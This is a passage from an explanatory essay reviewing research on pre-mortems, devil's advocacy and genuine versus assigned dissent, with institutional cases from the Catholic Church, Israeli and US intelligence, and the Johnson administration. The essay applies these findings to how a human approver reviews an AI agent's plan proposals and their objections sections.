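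*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested the idea again with a smaller and more familiar plan. It asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university about a possible security breach, giving them five days to change their passwords before they lost access to the network. The students rated their confidence that the plan would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, some did the same for complete success, and some did an unrelated task. Afterwards they rated the plan again.

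Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two groups. Imagining success made no reliable difference compared with the unrelated task, much as writing supporting reasons had almost no effect on Koriat's volunteers. The students also rated how well they understood the plan, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in groups. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference in confidence or understanding. This is mildly encouraging for an approver who works alone, though an experiment with so few students could easily miss a real difference. The finding also concerns only how people felt about the plan. Working alone, the manager might become as doubtful as she would with her colleagues but still not think of the households.

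Explaining an imagined outcome makes it seem more likely, so a pre-mortem should lower confidence even in an excellent plan. All these drops in confidence are therefore weak evidence that anyone has found a fault.

A pre-mortem also helps only people who were already too confident. Suppose that a successful merge would earn the company £10,000 and a failed one would cost it £15,000. On average, the company gains from any merge with more than a 60 per cent chance of success. One manager overestimates every plan's chances by 20 percentage points, another estimates them correctly, and a pre-mortem lowers both managers' estimates by 15 points. Each manager approves any plan to which she gives more than a 60 per cent chance.

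| | Sound merge: real chance 70% | Poor merge: real chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Overconfident manager** | 90% → 75%: approves, as before | 70% → 55%: now refuses, rightly |
| **Well-calibrated manager** | 70% → 55%: now refuses, wrongly | 50% → 35%: refuses, as before |

The pre-mortem leads the overconfident manager to reject the poor merge, which would have lost the company £2,500 on average, but it also leads the well-calibrated manager to reject the sound merge, which would have gained the same amount. Whether the company benefits from the pre-mortem depends on which kind of manager it employs and how many poor plans it receives.

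Well-calibrated people are not especially rare, at least on some tasks. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, gave people general-knowledge questions of medium difficulty. Those who had just received an unexpected gift were overconfident about their performance, but those in their ordinary mood judged it accurately. A pre-mortem that lowered everyone's confidence would have made the second group underconfident.

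In the table, both managers rate the sound merge 20 points above the poor one, before and after the exercise. The pre-mortem made them more cautious but no better at telling the two merges apart. To improve their ability to do so, it would have to lower confidence more for a bad plan than for a good one. The flu and password experiments could not show whether it does, because all participants in each experiment received the same plan.

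### Better plans

Koellinger and Treffers wrote in 2015 that they could find no empirical evidence that the pre-mortem works. They seem to have missed the flu experiment, but they were right that hardly anyone had measured whether it improved plans. Two attempts to measure this followed in 2016.

In Gallop's torpedo experiment, an expert panel rated the changes that pre-mortem teams made to the plan as more effective than those from other teams, but nobody carried out the plan. *Premortem light* (2016) tested a shortened pre-mortem on plans that people then had to follow. Forty-eight officer cadets at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges, using the pre-mortem for half and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the pre-mortem, their plans were better, they got stuck on one idea less often, and they made significantly fewer errors. The course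 took no longer overall.

This is the strongest evidence that a pre-mortem can improve outcomes, because the errors occurred while the plans were being carried out and did not depend on how anyone felt about them. It is one experiment, though, and the cadets wrote the plans, carried them out and saw the results almost at once, whereas an approver reviewing an AI agent's long proposal does none of these.

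Gandhi and colleagues also gave their participants a chance to act, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction. The pre-mortem left people less confident, but they acted no differently from the other groups. Perhaps there was less they could do, since a basketball fan cannot change the play-offs the way a team can change its plan. Still, the finding shows that doubt need not lead to action, even when people can earn money from a better result, as they could in every study except the one on health goals.

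EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems conducted over almost eight years on real projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility. It concluded that the method had greatly improved how well project teams identified risks. This is the practitioners' own assessment and mostly concerns finding risks, so it supports the claim that pre-mortems produce better reasons more than the claim that they produce better plans.

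Pre-mortems reliably lower confidence in a plan, and they often produce more reasons it might fail. One good experiment suggests that they improve experts' reasons, and another suggests that they improve plans. Nobody has shown that running a pre-mortem makes an approver more likely to refuse a bad plan without also making them more likely to refuse a good one.

### How organisations weaken it

Klein himself has complained about how firms use the method. In 2019 he wrote an unpublished paper, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors and professors of finance. A Capital Allocators podcast episode with the three of them, *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to do the exercise properly.

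Klein's 2007 instructions suggest how a pre-mortem could be done improperly. He contrasts it with an ordinary critique, in which the leader asks what *might* go wrong. An investment committee that puts "pre-mortem" on the agenda and then asks about possible risks has dropped the assumption of failure. If the senior partner speaks first and nobody has written anything down, the committee has no independent lists either. A form with a box labelled "pre-mortem findings" could leave out both, and the manager could fill it in after making up her mind.

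Problems can arise even when people follow the steps. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan, or drag it out in a futile attempt to remove every risk. A plan with very little risk may also have very little benefit. Five colleagues who have listed many possible disasters could persuade the manager to have staff spend months checking every record by hand, when a backup and some flags would have been enough.

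The opposite danger is that the exercise only leads to small repairs. *The Premortem* (2017), an article from the consultancy Adam Smith, Esq., quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem will usually get a plan adjusted, not abandoned. That suits a team whose project is basically sound, but an approver also needs to be able to say no. Klein's last step is to look for ways to strengthen the plan, so the manager would have to add the question of whether to drop it.

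Miller and Rosenblum also worry that the results of a pre-mortem could leak and undermine support for the strategy, so they ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An objections section cannot offer that protection because it is itself a written record. If the company keeps every proposal on file, whoever writes the objections knows that a lawyer or an angry customer may later read them, and has a reason to leave out the most damaging one.

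## Assigned and genuine dissent in groups

In a pre-mortem, everyone criticises the plan for a few minutes, whereas a devil's advocate criticises it alone while the others may go on supporting it. Managers might want such a critic because people in a group tend to go along with one another and often fail to mention things that only they know.

### Going along with the majority

Suppose the manager tells a meeting that she likes the merge, and two colleagues nod. The man from customer service thinks it is a mistake, but he assumes he has missed something and says nothing. The database engineer also has doubts, but takes the man's silence to mean he has no doubts. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* describes how the members of such a group come to believe that they agree completely because hardly anyone voices dissent.

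In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz, says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. Discussion therefore rarely overturns a first majority, but this doesn't prove that the other jurors gave in to pressure, since all of them heard the same trial and the majority may usually have been right. Nemeth thinks a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so one person who challenges it frees the others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

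If she is right, every group needs at least one dissenter. When nobody volunteers, the obvious remedy is to appoint someone.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also go wrong without any pressure, because its members never put together what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. Each member gets only part of the information, and that part makes the best option look worse than it is. The members can identify the best option only by pooling their facts.

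Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first of these experiments in 1985. In it, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when members had to pool it. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes that experiment and reports a larger one, in which groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all.

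| | What each student knew | What the three knew together |
|---|---|---|
| **Best candidate** | 3 advantages, 3 disadvantages | 7 advantages, 3 disadvantages |
| **Each of the other three** | 4 advantages, 2 disadvantages | 4 advantages, 6 disadvantages |

The students all knew the same strengths of the three weaker candidates, but each knew different weaknesses. Most therefore came to the discussion preferring the wrong pilot, which was reasonable given what each of them knew.

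Discussion should have corrected this, but groups often start bargaining over their first preferences before they have exchanged many facts. Facts that everybody knows also come up more often, because more people can mention them. The groups with incomplete information mentioned 79 per cent of the facts that all three members knew and 55 per cent of those that only one knew. The members of one group compared preferences, found that they already agreed, and finished without discussing a single attribute.

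A meeting about an AI agent's plan proposal could easily go the same way. Everyone has read the proposal, so everyone can discuss the quiet hours and the morning check, but only customer service knows that whole families register at one address, and only the engineer knows there is no backup.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement would help by assembling groups based on which pilot each student preferred before the discussion.

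| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all three were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Unsurprisingly, groups did better when one member already preferred the right pilot. The second row is more interesting because the dissenters in those groups were wrong too. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned more of the facts, including facts about the candidate nobody had wanted. A mistaken objection can evidently still lead people to the right answer if they discuss it.

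This benefit of mistaken dissent was barely statistically significant, and about three-quarters of those groups still chose the wrong pilot. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and did not find it. In their study, 12 per cent of groups succeeded when the researchers tried to create disagreement, compared with 24 per cent when they did not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the attempt to create disagreement mostly failed, since at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences.

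The link between pooling facts and choosing well is better established. Nicholson cites an analysis of 25 years of hidden-profile research in which the share of unique information that members pooled correlated at .56 with the quality of their decision. The share of the discussion they spent on that information correlated at only .25. So the customer service colleague does need to bring up households, but he may not need to discuss them at length.

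### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

Companies can rarely guarantee disagreement on a committee through their choice of members, so business strategy researchers have tested procedures that create it.

With devil's advocacy, some members draft a plan and another member or subgroup attacks it, without having to propose an alternative. With dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose a rival plan, often by reversing the assumptions behind the first, and the group debates the two. Cosier regards this extra requirement as the fundamental difference between the methods. Researchers usually compare both methods with consensus, in which members talk freely until they reach a decision they all accept.

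A devil's advocate might argue that the merge's matching rule will delete real customers' records. In dialectical inquiry, she would instead assume the opposite of what the plan assumes, that two records at one address usually belong to two people, and propose a plan to fit, such as keeping every record and flagging possible duplicates. In an objections section, the objections are a form of devil's advocacy and the rejected alternatives are a brief form of dialectical inquiry.

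David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in 1986. Groups that used either of the first two, which are forms of structured conflict, produced better recommendations and underlying assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers an explanation. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their members working individually, but consensus groups did not.

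Other studies compare the two methods with basing the decision on an analysis and a proposal prepared by staff experts, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the expert approach. This is much closer to an approver's position, with the AI agent as the staff expert. Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on both methods in a 1990 meta-analysis. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it and a 1996 review as evidence that artificial dissent improves the quality of group decisions.

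It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, favour dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad suspects that leadership contributed to the difference, because managers led the groups in the field and the laboratory groups had no leader.

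Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that where these methods beat consensus, the structure they impose, rather than the dissent, could account for the improvement. A group that follows one of them also has to divide up the work, spell out its assumptions and go through them in order. To find out what the dissent itself contributes, a researcher has to keep everything else the same.

### The same words from a believer and a role-player

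Nemeth did this in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions*, a *Spirituality & Health* article adapted from her book on dissent.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would favour a low figure, and everyone did choose one below $150,000. The comments that each participant saw on the screen, supposedly from the other three, came from a script. Two of the three always agreed with her. The last one, person B, did one of three things:

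- agreed as well
- argued for high compensation, apparently out of conviction
- argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

B used the same arguments in both dissenting versions. The participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did.

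Nemeth and her colleagues use the term bolstering for what happens when a person hears an objection, knows that the speaker is only playing a part, and responds by thinking of more reasons why she was right. For example, a manager who knows that an analyst is arguing against the merge only because it is the analyst's turn might spend the time preparing her case for it, and end up surer that she is right.

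The evidence for this is a little weaker than Nemeth's account of it. She compares the devil's advocate with the sincere dissenter and shows that the role-player was worse at getting people to consider both sides. To show that the role-player made people more one-sided than they would otherwise have been, she would need to compare the role-player's groups with the groups where B simply agreed, which she doesn't do. A company choosing between an appointed critic and no critic would want that second comparison.

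The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), addressed the possibility that people in the first experiment ignored the devil's advocate because they assumed the arguments weren't sincere. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting comments from a script. There were four kinds of dissenter, three of them assigned to play devil's advocate. The group knew that one of these three disagreed with the position she had to argue, knew that another agreed with it, and didn't know what the third thought. The fourth dissenter held the same view and had no assigned role.

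After the discussion, the participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, whatever the group knew about their real opinions. The most telling comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who agreed with her own arguments. Both used the same words, and the group knew that both believed what they were saying. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to say it.

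Nemeth's explanation is that people see little point in engaging with a dissenter who is playing a part, because they can't persuade her. A sincere dissenter also shows some courage by sticking to an unpopular view, which makes others wonder whether they might be wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The experiment also measured how many ideas people had after the discussion, and as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues remark about this kind of research, more creative solutions are not necessarily better ones. Someone who thinks of more options may still choose a harmful one.

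### Looking for evidence and dropping a losing plan

Two German experiments compared real and assigned dissent in groups whose members talked to each other, and measured an outcome closer to a decision. In both, researchers first asked people what they preferred, then formed groups of three whose members either all agreed or did not. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate, so the experiments could test the effects of real and assigned dissent separately and together.

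In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied biased information seeking, a group's tendency to choose information that supports the view it already favours, among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy.

Confidence was an important part of the explanation. People who are sure of a choice see little reason to look for evidence against it, and a colleague who really disagrees makes them less sure. Lower confidence can therefore lead people to look for more evidence, a benefit that the pre-mortem experiments could not show. The manager may learn something that distinguishes a bad merge from a good one if her doubts lead her to ask for pairs where the addresses match but the names differ, but not if she only feels uneasy.

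Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell when group members had disagreed beforehand and the group also used a devil's advocate.

This result suggests that assigned dissent is a useful addition to genuine dissent but a poor substitute for it. Perhaps the procedure gave people who already had doubts a regular occasion to voice them, whereas in a group that agreed, the advocate had no doubters to draw out. If the first night's merge had deleted some real customers' records and the agent proposed to carry on with the second half, an appointed critic might help the engineer speak up, but only if the engineer already had misgivings.

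However, less escalation is not always an improvement, and Greitemeyer and colleagues themselves discuss how rational the escalation was. A plan that has gone badly so far can still be the best one available. For example, if the agent had corrected the matching rule after the first night, stopping halfway might leave the company with three databases instead of two.

### When a devil's advocate helped

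One experiment seems to contradict Nemeth. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a hidden-profile task and appointed a devil's advocate in some of them. The groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely.

The task was a murder mystery devised by Stasser, in which each member has clues that the others lack. Roberto (2012) writes in *Devil's Advocates*, a blog post about the study, that the advocates were told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. He and his co-authors did not observe the advocates, so we don't know how closely they followed these instructions.

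Differences in what the studies compared explain part of the contradiction. Waddell and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with free discussion, and had no groups with a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate could be better than none and still worse than a sincere dissenter, which would also fit the German experiment on information seeking. Some of the conflict remains, because the devil's advocates in Nemeth's second experiment made no significant difference.

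The difference between the tasks probably explains more. In the murder mystery, group members had facts that would solve the problem if somebody asked for them. Nemeth does not describe giving group members different facts to pool. In her first experiment, every comment the participant read was scripted. In the second, only the dissenter used a script, but the others were discussing a management problem, not piecing together clues. Her devil's advocates therefore had to help mainly by making people think harder, whereas Waddell's could also help by getting somebody to mention a clue.

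The advocates' instructions support the same conclusion. Nemeth's advocate typed a prepared case and could not ask questions and wait for answers, while Waddell's was supposed to question people. In other research, Roberto has found that devil's advocates are more effective when they get people to explore new options than when they only criticize existing ones. An analyst who calls the merge reckless in the meeting may provoke a defence of it. She is likely to hear about the families if she asks each person how the matching rule would affect the customers they deal with.

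The researchers also measured different things. In the murder mystery, a group's answer was either right or wrong, whereas Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions. Someone could write a one-sided list of thoughts and still change her answer when a decisive clue turns up, or write a balanced list and keep her original answer.

These experiments differ in task, instructions and measure, so they don't show how much each difference contributes to the results. The most plausible reading is that an assigned critic can bring out facts that other group members have, but is much less effective at changing how people think about facts they already know. An experiment that compared a questioning advocate, an arguing advocate and a sincere dissenter on the same hidden-profile task would test this properly.

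Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit of a devil's advocate may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the information people start with points more firmly to the wrong answer. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more affective conflict, which is personal friction rather than disagreement about the problem, and this could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, genuine dissent has similar drawbacks, including longer discussions and less cohesive groups.

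### An objection that somebody ordered

Readers of an objections section know that someone required it, just as a group knows that its devil's advocate was assigned the role. In Nemeth's second experiment, the devil's advocate believed the position they argued and still had no effect. Showing that an objection is sincere may therefore not be enough to make it influence readers.

One problem with assigned dissent is that the objection appears whether or not the plan is bad. Suppose 20 of every 100 merges are bad. The customer service colleague, who speaks up only when something worries him, objects to 12 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. An analyst who is required to object will object to all 100.

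| | Objections to bad merges | Objections to sound merges | Chance that a merge is bad, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colleague who objects when worried** | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| **Analyst who must always object** | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The colleague's genuine objection gives the manager good reason to stop and look, even before she has heard his argument. Because the analyst was assigned to object, the manager can learn only from what the analyst says. It is therefore partly reasonable for people to discount a role-player's objection, but they are wrong to discount its content as well.

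An assigned objection can still be very useful when it gives the approver a fact she didn't have. The force of a warning like "This merge may have unforeseen consequences" depends entirely on how seriously she takes whoever wrote it, and the warning invites her to think of reasons why the merge will be fine. "The rule matched 4,000 pairs of records with the same address and different first names" gives her something to check, and it is just as alarming if it was written under orders. Including the fact in the proposal also helps a committee, because everyone has then read it and anyone can bring it up.

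An objections section can't include what only a manager's colleagues know, but it could point her to the people to ask. If it ended with "Customer service may know how many households share an address", she might find the one person who really disagrees. Helping her find that person would be a better use of an assigned objection than making it sound heartfelt.

Nemeth thinks one assigned exercise comes close to genuine dissent. She told Schlitz that at the investment firm Finchwood Capital, people who have decided to buy a stock then spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong, and have to answer questions about it. She gives no figures on whether this improved the firm's choices. If it works, it may be because people make the effort to find the objections themselves, which a manager who only reads an objections section does not do.

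## Organisations that made dissent compulsory

The devil's advocates in the experiments served for a single session, so they never had to keep objecting in front of colleagues who had come to expect it. Some organisations have made objecting a permanent duty. The Catholic Church gave the task to one official, Israeli military intelligence to a small office, and US intelligence to its analysts in general. President Lyndon Johnson's administration gave it, informally, to George Ball, a senior State Department official who already doubted its policy in Vietnam.

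None of these cases has a control group, so nobody knows what the organisation would have decided without its objector. The cases can show how compulsory dissent works and where it fails, but not how many mistakes it prevented.

| | Who had to object | Who had to answer | Objector's power | Evidence that decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholic Church before 1983** | The promoter of the faith | The candidate's lawyer | Formal objections, but the pope decided | No count of candidates who failed because of him |
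| **Israeli military intelligence** | The devil's advocate office | Nobody in particular | Direct access to the intelligence chief and national leaders | In two well-known cases it was right and had no visible effect |
| **US intelligence after 2004** | Analysts, usually about their own work | Usually the same analysts | No power to block a conclusion | Broader analysis, but no measured gain in accuracy |
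| **Johnson administration** | George Ball | Nobody | A regular hearing | None, and the war escalated |

### The promoter of the faith

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (2023). Its formal title was promoter of the faith. The holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for beatification or canonisation, the two steps by which the Church declares a dead person a saint. A lawyer for the candidate replied.

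John Paul II kept the promoter's office in 1983 but changed the job, though people often say he abolished it. *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) makes the promoter chair of the meeting of theologians who assess a candidate. He votes in that meeting and writes its report, and he attends the later meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote. The law no longer requires him to argue against the candidate. Historians, theologians, a board of doctors for claimed miraculous healings, and officials called relators, who write up each case by the standards of critical history, now share the work of finding problems.

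Canonisations later became much more frequent, but the increase is not a reliable measure of how many the old promoter had been preventing. The same law let local bishops open inquiries themselves and simplified the process, as they had repeatedly asked, so more candidates could reach Rome. If the Church had approved 20 of 40 candidates in one period and 60 of 120 in the next, canonisations would have tripled although each candidate's chances were the same. The pope also makes the final decision, and one pope may want more saints than another.

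Even a higher approval rate would be hard to interpret, since the extra candidates might have deserved approval. No independent test shows whether a canonisation was a mistake, whereas researchers in the hidden-profile experiments knew which pilot was best. To find out what the promoter prevented, a historian would have to search the old files for cases that stopped after he objected, on the grounds he raised. That search would still miss any weak candidate whose supporters never applied because they expected him to defeat the case.

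### Israel's devil's advocate office

After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, its military intelligence directorate set up an office to challenge its own assessments. Kuperwasser (2007) describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. He had run the directorate's research division for five years, so the office had been criticising his own staff. It regularly wrote papers against the analysts' conclusions and also worked through disasters that the defence establishment thought unlikely. It sent its memos directly to the head of the directorate and to all major decision-makers.

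Kuperwasser says that people gave the office's conclusions strong consideration, but his account of the office includes no decision that those conclusions changed. Ordinary analysts were also allowed to write "different opinion" memos disagreeing with their own department, but rarely did. He suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. An outsider might also suspect that analysts doubted a memo would help their careers, although Kuperwasser says senior officers did not criticise those who wrote one.

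During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli ship off the coast and killed four people. The devil's advocate had correctly argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles of this kind. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* lists this among the cases where the contrary opinion made an impact. However, the warning did not protect the crew, because the ship was sailing with its anti-missile system off after naval intelligence had dismissed the possibility that Hezbollah had the missiles.

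The office was right again in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that between 21 and 27 September its head challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, in two papers sent to military and political leaders and in two meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the region changing as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations. Hamas attacked on 7 October. This is the officer's own account, from a letter he wrote that December, but it is specific about dates and readers. Although Israeli intelligence had an office for questioning assumptions, The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that it had no effective institutional process for doing so.

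Leaders also ignored people who had not been assigned to disagree, so the officer's role may not explain why they ignored him. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that many junior analysts and border sentries correctly warned their superiors of a large attack. A sergeant in military intelligence emailed senior officers that Hamas had practised its plan, which no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings by saying that the plan sounded imaginary to him. Hanauer and Connell blame leaders who would not give up their assumptions and a hierarchy that stifled dissent. Either problem could lead an organisation to ignore a warning, whether or not the person giving it was appointed to object.

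These two warnings are also famous because they came true. Nobody can say how good the office's judgment was without a count of its false alarms. An office whose job is to challenge the prevailing view will tend to predict trouble whenever the analysts predict calm. If this one had sent out a similar paper in each of ten quiet autumns, its readers would have had some reason to take the eleventh less seriously.

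The office's influence also seems to have depended on trust, which no rule could supply. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of a history of the office, reports the history's finding that the office was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it.

### The American requirement

The 1973 war surprised US intelligence too. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. In January 1974, Marchio writes, Colby's deputy Daniel Graham had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, very similar to an objections section, to estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. The dissent might go in an annex, clearly labelled as artificial.

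Colby's staff interviewed the managers who would have to work under such a system. Some objected that role-playing pushes the critic toward increasingly extreme positions. One intelligence officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do, other than worry, about a contrary view that the agencies themselves had no reason to accept. Others thought colleagues should question a paper while its authors were still drafting it. The managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real impact. Colby's initiative never produced a permanent system, though Marchio thinks its lessons encouraged later ones.

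Congress required alternative analysis in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Analysts can meet the requirement with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing a conclusion, such as devil's advocacy or comparison with rival hypotheses. In most cases, the analyst who wrote the assessment now also raises the objections to it.

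Twelve years later, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study, reported that the agencies were using these techniques more but still not systematically evaluating whether they worked. In its pilot study, publications that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than those that did not, but in some cases readers could not see the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique.

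A broader range of outcomes is useful if it includes the one that happens, but it does not show that analysts judged the probabilities better. The analysts who used the techniques may also have been more thorough to begin with, or had more time. RAND's researchers recommended controlled experiments under conditions like those in the agencies.

Spreading the duty among all analysts can also weaken it. Hanauer and Connell note that the US abolished its post of national intelligence officer for warning in 2011, on the grounds that every analyst was responsible for warning in their own area. They add that analysts receive little or no training for it. The duty could weaken in the same way in the merge if the company told all its departments to raise concerns. Customer service might assume that the database engineer had checked the matching rule, and the engineer might assume that customer service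 would know about the households.

### George Ball's regular hearing

James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, describes "the domestication of dissenters" among officials who doubted the war in *How Could Vietnam Happen* (Thomson, 1968). When Ball, then undersecretary of state, began to voice doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak from time to time, and the escalation continued. Thomson supposes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing.

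Ball's objections were sincere, but his colleagues turned him into a devil's advocate by giving his disagreement a place on the agenda. Like the advocate in Nemeth's second experiment who believed her own arguments, he may have found that sincerity was not enough, because once objecting was his role, people could listen politely without asking whether he had a point.

Bill Moyers was another doubter like Ball, and the president is said to have greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove". The administration also sent doubters to calm its critics, because they sounded sympathetic. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on this. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the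 title.

He says they stayed because of the "effectiveness" trap. An official loses influence if he objects too often, so he gives way on today's issue to win a later one. An approver's colleague might reason the same way and let the merge pass because she wants the manager's support on next year's budget.

All this comes from one participant, Thomson, who wrote during the war and was highly critical of it. He allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. He gives no example of a decision that Ball changed, but if someone dropped a proposal rather than defend it in front of Ball, that would be hard to find out.

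### From safeguard to ritual

Ball's case shows how a safeguard can become a ritual. The objector's colleagues come to expect him to oppose every plan. They then discount what he says as part of his role, and may even bolster their own view in response. Finally, they cite the hearing they gave him as proof of their diligence. His objection then makes a bad plan easier to approve, because a plan that has faced a devil's advocate looks safer than one nobody has challenged.

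The last step can happen without cynicism. Critics had argued that military culture might stifle diversity of opinion in Israeli intelligence, and Kuperwasser replied partly by pointing to the devil's advocate office. He may have been right about the culture, but the office's existence shows only that somebody objects. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, writes that his own role as devil's advocate strengthens decision-makers' confidence in intelligence. That added confidence is justified only if the criticism has made the intelligence better.

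An objections section could fail in the same way. Suppose the company requires one in every plan proposal. In January, the manager reads that the matching rule treats different people at the same address as one person, and she stops the merge. By June she has seen three hundred objections, most of them to harmless changes, and she scrolls past them to the approval button, as people may well do after repeated requests. In July another merge deletes the records of real customers. The company has a record that the agent described the risk and the manager accepted it, but the objections section did not protect the customers.

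The Church's old procedure required somebody to reply to each objection, a requirement Ball's colleagues did not face. A similar rule could require the manager to write down why an objection fails or what she has changed in response. She could still write "noted", but a reviewer could see that she had given no reason.

### Why keep a standing objector

A permanent role protects the person who dissents. The head of the Israeli office was doing his job when he contradicted one of the army's central beliefs four times in a week. The sergeant had no such protection. A promoter of the faith could likewise attack a popular candidate without anyone concluding that he disliked her, but a junior employee who attacks the manager's favourite project may have to explain himself.

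The protection is partial. According to the history that INSS reviewed, the Israeli office's criticism strained its relations with the research division, and an objector who stays out of the analysts' discussions can lose touch with the details. The authors recommend more dialogue with the analysts. That could make the criticism better informed, but an objector who wants to stay on good terms with the analysts has a reason to go easy on them.

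A standing role also leaves a record. The officer circulated his two papers in September, so an inquiry can ask who received them and what each reader did next. The sergeant's email left a record too, but a standing role requires someone to write the objection down even when nobody volunteers one.

By the history's standard, the office succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not its own predictions come true. An office could meet that standard while leaders ignored all its warnings. But the argument does point to a benefit that lists of changed decisions would miss. An analyst who knows that somebody will attack her paper may check its weakest assumption before she hands it in, and the objector may then find no serious flaw.

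## Language models as devil's advocates in human groups

A standing role only partly protects the person who has to object. A language model has no career to lose, so several research teams have had one play devil's advocate in a group chat.

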